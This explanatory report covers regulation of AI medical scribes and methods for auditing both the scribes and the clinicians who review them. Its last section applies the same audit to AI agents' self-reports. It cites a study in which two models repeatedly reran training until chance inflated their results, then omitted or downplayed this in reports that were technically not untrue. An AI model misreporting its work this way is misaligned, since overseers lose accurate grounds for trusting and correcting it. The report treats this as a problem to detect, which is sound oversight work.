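| Summarises, and also offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
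| Saves transcripts without review, then decides on follow-up tests and orders them | Yes |

Two scribes that work identically can therefore have different legal status because one manufacturer claims more for its product. A disclaimer doesn't help a manufacturer that advertises medical functions elsewhere. Hallucinations don't automatically change a scribe's status, since the MHRA says that unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. A summarising scribe that invents a blood test, as some did in Ontario, doesn't necessarily become a medical device.

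It is less clear whether a scribe designed to add diagnoses would be exempt. The exempt products are not supposed to provide information beyond what the doctor and patient discussed, and the exempt coding tool must not deduce a diagnosis from hints. At least one vendor counts an unstated diagnosis as faithful if it is a reasonable inference. If a manufacturer promoted this as a feature, its scribe might count as a medical device.

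The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, objects to the exemption for summaries. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the college points out that a scribe has to judge which information is important enough to include. It also warns that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and their hospitals. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the guidance.

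The decision also relaxed an earlier NHS England rule that required suppliers on its registry to hold Class I device status, the lowest-risk category. In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario cited that requirement as an example for Ontario to consider, eleven weeks before MHRA published its exemption. Relaxing the rule may matter less than it sounds, because only devices in higher classes need certification by an outside body, so Class I status never proved that anyone independent had checked a scribe's notes.

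Other countries draw similar lines. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting said that scribes generally fall outside Canada's device rules. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) said in 2025 that a scribe becomes a device if it proposes diagnoses or treatments that the clinician hadn't mentioned. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative support software from the devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It also exempted some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, regardless of how well they do so.

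### What the rules expect of the clinician

When a British hospital buys an AI scribe, NHS safety standards require both the supplier and the hospital to document the hazards, whether or not the scribe is a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask what evidence the supplier has on accuracy, including error and omission rates validated by users such as clinicians.

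The guidance is unusually specific, since it names omissions separately. But it is advice to buyers, and it sets no maximum rate, so a supplier could satisfy it with almost any number. It also doesn't define an error or an omission, so one supplier could count strictly and another leniently. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* doesn't resolve this for buyers, because it leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

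All of these rules and recommendations rely on the clinician who signs the note:

| Source | What it expects of the clinician | Does it require a test of how many errors clinicians catch? |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA, for exempt scribes | Review and correct the draft as needed | No |
| NHS England | Review and approve the output before anyone relies on it | No, but it calls for continuing audits of clinical notes |
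| VA, for its scribe pilot | Provide human oversight | Not specified, but staff need "adequate" training and assessment |
| OntarioMD | Review the note | No |
| Ontario auditor's recommendation | Confirm the review in the software | No |

In MHRA's examples, the clinician's review helps to justify the exemption. Every exempt product produces something for a clinician to check, while the one that saves transcripts without review is a device. That product also orders tests by itself, so the example doesn't show whether the lack of review alone would make it a device. But a manufacturer can rely on the clinician's review to support an exemption without showing that clinicians notice when an allergy has been left out.

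The same guidance calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first. A reminder to check the note is a warning, so by that reasoning a manufacturer should do more than display one, for example by making the source of each statement easy to find.

NHS England recognises that the human check can fail. Its guidance lists automation bias as a risk organisations need to mitigate, and its joint letter with MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), tells hospital boards to consider it. Neither document gives a method for finding out whether clinicians at a particular hospital are missing errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the exemption relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

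The audits that NHS England calls for come closest to testing whether clinicians catch errors. NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and the joint letter adds that contracts should let hospitals audit compliance, including when the AI model changes. A hospital could compare signed notes with recordings and count the errors that clinicians missed. But it could also call it an audit if it only compared the vendor's accuracy figures from month to month, or only checked that every note was signed.

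## How to audit the tool and its reviewer together

To find out what clinicians miss, a hospital has to compare the recording, the first draft and the signed record of the same consultation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison for an older technology, dictation software. Doctors dictated notes, software transcribed them, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers checked 217 notes from two US health organisations against the original audio at each stage.

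| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite this dictation study as evidence that human review works, but transcriptionists made most of the corrections (middle row). They removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. Doctors who use an AI scribe usually have no transcriptionist.

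### The sequence

An audit of a scribe and the doctors who sign its notes could follow seven steps:

1. Keep the audio, the first draft and the signed text, with the date and the software version.
2. Sample consultations by setting and risk.
3. Build an answer key from the recording.
4. Fix the review standard before anyone looks for errors.
5. Count the errors in the draft.
6. Count them again in the signed record, with the same key and standard.
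7. Repeat the audit after each software update.

The hospital could choose visits at random in advance, ask those patients for permission, and keep only their recordings, deleting them when the audit ends. Doctors shouldn't know which visits it has chosen, or they may check those drafts more carefully. The audit has to use the first draft, before anyone edited it. California now requires police to keep such drafts.

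A purely random sample will contain few difficult visits. Suppose 10% of consultations involve an interpreter. An auditor could take half the sample from those visits, then weight the results to match the hospital's mix. If 10% of the interpreted visits and 4% of the others led to a serious error, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 7%.

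To build their answer key, Zhou's team played each recording repeatedly at different speeds and looked up unclear details in the patient's record. They could also see the transcriptionist's version, which may have led them to repeat some of its mistakes. When auditing a scribe, whoever lists the facts should work without seeing the scribe's draft. The signed record may contain things the doctor saw but didn't say aloud, so the auditor should ask the doctor about any statement that the recording doesn't support. The doctor's answer isn't proof, so the auditor should count those statements separately.

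The review standard matters because the same suspected errors can produce very different error rates depending on the instructions auditors follow. Auditors should also see drafts and signed records mixed together without labels, because they may look less carefully for errors in a text if they know a doctor has already corrected it.

Besides recording the two totals from steps 5 and 6, the auditor needs to follow each error from the draft to the signed record and note whether the doctor corrected it, left it or replaced it with another mistake. The auditor also needs to count separately any errors that appear only in the signed record.

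Step 7 assumes that the hospital knows when the software has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only record the date of each note. A hospital can ask for notice of updates in its contract. It can also run a fixed set of recordings through the scribe every month, several times each, to look for unannounced changes. That would test only the tool, so the hospital has to repeat the whole audit to see how doctors respond to the new drafts.

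### From draft errors to residual errors

A simple formula connects the two counts:

**Residual error rate** = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 53 of a hospital's 1,000 draft notes contain a serious error. If doctors catch 30% of those errors, they correct about 16 and leave about 37, so about 3.7% of the signed notes still contain a serious error.

The 53 in 1,000 is the rate Taylor and colleagues found in the UC Davis pilot, and the 30% is close to the share of errors physicians caught in the planted-error test of replies to patients' messages. Nobody has measured both rates on the same notes, so the 37 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real hospital. It may also be too low, because the 53 excludes any serious errors that the UC Davis physicians missed in their own drafts.

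In the dictation study, doctors reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 32 to 17, a catch rate of 47%. At that rate, about 28 notes in the example would still have a significant error. The 47% is a net figure, so if the doctors also introduced some errors, they caught more than it suggests. The formula leaves out errors that the reviewer adds, so an auditor who finds any should add their rate to the result.

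An overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 30 serious omissions, of which doctors catch 20%, and 20 serious inventions, of which they catch 50%. They correct 16 of the 50 errors, or 32%. If an update eliminates the inventions, doctors will catch 6 of the remaining 30 errors, or 20%. Their catch rate falls even though they check as well as before and sign off on fewer errors, 24 instead of 34. Auditors should therefore report separate catch rates for omissions, inventions and distortions.

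### How many notes and errors an audit needs

For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the number of notes is:

**Sample size** = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs about 456 notes (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence).

Only about 23 of those 456 notes would contain a serious error, too few to measure the catch rate well. If doctors corrected 30% of those errors, the estimate would have a margin of about 19 points either way. The hospital would have to audit about 2,000 notes to collect 100 serious errors. If it planted 100 errors, it could estimate a 30% catch rate to within 9 points without waiting for that many to occur naturally.

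If an audit found a 5% error rate in 456 draft notes and reviewers caught 30% of 100 planted errors, the estimated error rate after review would be 3.5%, and plausibly between 2% and 5%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the draft error rate. Counting errors directly in the 456 signed records would give a similar margin of error, and comparing the two results would be a check on both. If the signed records contain many more errors than estimated, doctors may be adding errors, or the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

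These sample sizes are large enough only if the notes are independent, but notes by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If each doctor contributes ten notes and the correlation between notes by the same doctor is 0.1, the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many notes, or about 870. An auditor also needs about 900 notes from before an update and 900 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the update has halved a 5% error rate.

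Making the answer keys takes the most time. In a study by Savkov and colleagues, clinicians took about an hour to list the facts from a ten-minute consultation, so 456 keys would take one person about twelve weeks of full-time work. A hospital could have a language model list the facts and ask people to check a sample of the lists. A small practice could pool its notes with other practices that use the same scribe, but the result would describe doctors across the group rather than that practice's own.

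### Planting errors in live work

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag while the screener is working. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), real threats are so rare that screeners become worse at spotting them, and without the projected ones they would almost never find out how well they were doing. The software also records the share of projected threats that each screener detects, which averaged 88% at the airport in the study.

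US clinical laboratories face a similar test. They must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on the work that AI companies delegate to AI agents.

A hospital could alter one detail in a draft before the doctor opens it, for example by deleting a penicillin allergy, and record whether the doctor restores it. Aviation security rules from the European Union (2023) offer some safeguards to copy:

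| Rule for airport screening | Possible equivalent for medical notes |
|---|---|
| The screener gets no hint that a fictional threat is coming | Doctors know that the programme exists but not which drafts it alters |
| A message appears after every fictional threat, caught or missed, and stays until the screener clears it | When the doctor tries to sign, the software shows the planted error and won't file the note until the doctor has confirmed the correct text |
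| A message also appears if the screener responds when there was no fictional threat | The audit counts correct statements that doctors wrongly change |
| Only authorised people can manage the system, and an administrator is responsible for its settings | A named person approves every type of planted error and can stop the programme |
| The system can store each screener's results for at least 12 months | The hospital keeps results long enough to compare them across software updates |

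The number of correct statements a reviewer wrongly changes matters because a doctor who deleted every doubtful sentence would catch most of the invented details planted in the summary but still produce a poor record.

Planting an error in a medical note requires more safeguards than showing a fictional gun on a screener's monitor, because a colleague might read the false dose or other software might copy it into a prescription. The hospital should alter only a locked copy that no other person or system can use. If the doctor abandons the note or the software crashes, the original draft should return automatically. Urgent cases should be exempt. After each test, the software should compare the filed record with the original draft to confirm that the planted error is gone and the doctor's genuine corrections remain.

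A hospital that can't guarantee all this can run the test outside its live records. Rabotin and colleagues put known errors into acted conversations to test scribes, and the same approach would work for reviewers. A doctor could see an actor playing a patient, then check an altered draft of that visit. No patient's record would be at risk, but the doctor would know it was a test and might read more carefully than usual.

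Even in live work, a catch rate for planted errors may be too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats, and 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Because odd-looking threats are usually easier to spot, the researchers think airport detection rates overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They consider the rates better for comparing screeners than for measuring absolute performance.

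For a hospital, the best planted errors are copies of mistakes its own AI scribe has made. Omissions are harder to plant than wrong doses, because notes often repeat a fact and every mention has to be removed. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make doctors check more carefully. That would be good for patients, but the catch rate during the test would then be a poor estimate of the share of errors doctors catch when no test is running.

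Airports use the results to judge individual screeners. The EU rules require each screener to be evaluated every six months, and many airports retrain those who miss too many projected threats. If 100 planted errors were split evenly among 20 doctors, each would get only five, and a doctor who catches 30% of errors would have a 17% chance of catching none of them. Results from so few errors are useful to doctors as private feedback, but they don't justify ranking or disciplining anyone.

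### Estimating the errors that auditors missed

Auditors overlook errors too. If two of them check the same notes separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors neither found:

**Estimated total** = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the errors, there are 40 in total (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so both missed about four.

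In a subset of 33 notes, two annotators on Zhou's team found 329 different errors, but both marked only 171 of them. If each found about 250, the formula estimates a total of about 365, so about 36 errors were found by neither. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor changes to everyday words, but 32 involved clinical information.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both reviewers miss the same kind of error, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the notes in the first example also lacked 20 facts that neither reviewer thought to look for. Their lists would be the same, so the formula would still give 40, although the true total was 60. Omissions are the errors both reviewers are most likely to miss, so one should check against a fact sheet while the other works without one. Two language models from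 the same company would be a poor pair because they may miss the same errors.

Reviewers with different specialties can cause the opposite problem. If one concentrates on medicines and the other on examinations, their lists may share only nine errors, and the formula would double the total to 80.

Errors that the auditor misses distort the error rate more than the catch rate, which is the share of draft errors that doctors corrected. An auditor who finds a random 80% of the draft errors will underestimate the error rate by a fifth, but the catch rate will still be about right. If the auditor tends to find the obvious errors, which doctors also notice, the catch rate will look too high.

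### What edit rates, complaints and patients add

A hospital can treat a sudden change in edit rates as a reason to look more closely, but it can't reliably estimate the number of errors in the drafts from those rates. In the UC Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors rated 26 drafts and reported no error above negligible severity, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family physicians changed only 8.3%, although some of their drafts contained errors. The ear, nose and throat doctors were probably rewriting for style, but only three took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

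User reports provide details that an edit rate can't. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) distinguishes feedback on a single visit, which can identify a specific error, from doctors' broader reflections on the product after repeated use. In those reflections, some doctors said the notes needed little editing, while others described extensive editing as a burden. Neither kind of feedback gives an error rate, and complaints could fall because the notes improved or because users got tired of reporting problems.

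Patients who can read their notes may notice a missing symptom or an illness attributed to the wrong relative. Because they see the signed record, they find residual errors, which the doctor missed and so couldn't report when signing. Patients who choose to read their notes and complain aren't a random sample, so a hospital would learn more by asking a random group of patients to check a recent note and recording how many reply. Few patients could check a drug dose or an examination finding from memory, so their answers would supplement the comparison with the recording but couldn't replace it.

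### An AI agent's report of its own work

People also rely on AI summaries to supervise AI systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, such as writing software or running experiments. It usually writes a report when it finishes, and the person responsible may read only that report before accepting the work.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared AI models' reports on their own work with what the models had done. For the research group Epoch AI, they gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them to invent a better technique for training language models. Neither model came close to a recent method designed by people. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance variation made their results look better. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for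 some of the results, while Sol's didn't mention them at all.

The reports also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, came from existing work, or both. Owen and Bye say the reports "weren't directly untrue", so a checker who looked only for false statements might have passed them. In the same way, a faithfulness check passes a medical note that leaves out an allergy.

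Most of the audit sequence also applies to an agent's reports. The organisation keeps the agent's full log, its first report and the approved version. An auditor builds a fact sheet from the log without reading the report. For research, the sheet would include how many runs the agent tried, which ones failed, how it chose the result it reported, and whose method it started from. The auditor then checks for each fact in the first report and in the approved version. The residual-error formula and the sample sizes are the same.

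| Part of the audit | Medical note | AI agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source for the answer key | Recording of the conversation | Log of commands, files and results |
| Example of a serious omission | A drug allergy | Repeated runs that inflated a result |
| What the reviewer knows first-hand | The conversation, from having taken part | Often nothing |
| Can someone repeat the event? | No | Often, by running the code again |

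The biggest difference is that the clinician was present at the conversation, while an overseer often saw none of the agent's work. A doctor may notice a missing allergy because she remembers the patient mentioning it. An overseer who reads that a method improved results has no memory of the 20 failed attempts the summary left out. Overseers will probably miss more omissions than doctors unless they open the log, so catch rates measured on doctors can't be used for overseers.

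Overseers also have some advantages. A log can be more complete than a recording, which misses nods and glances. An overseer can also test a claim instead of only comparing texts, whereas a doctor can't rerun a consultation to find out what the patient would have said. For example, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded the gains from reruns.

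Pistillo and colleagues propose planted-error tests for people who review AI agents' work. An auditor could remove a known failed run from a copy of a report, or change a result, and record whether the reviewer notices before approving it. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of such reviewers, and they warn that people may perform better when they suspect a test.

The test has to cover every step between a problem and the person who might catch it. Doctors are supposed to read every draft they sign, but people overseeing AI agents may see only a small selection of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week, after software has filtered and summarised them. Suppose 100 reports contain a serious omission, software passes 10 of them to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 3. The reviewer's catch rate is 30%, but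 the organisation's is only 3%. An auditor who planted errors only in the reports that reached a reviewer would miss the other 90. The auditor therefore has to plant some errors in reports that the software would not have selected, and include some of those reports in the random sample.
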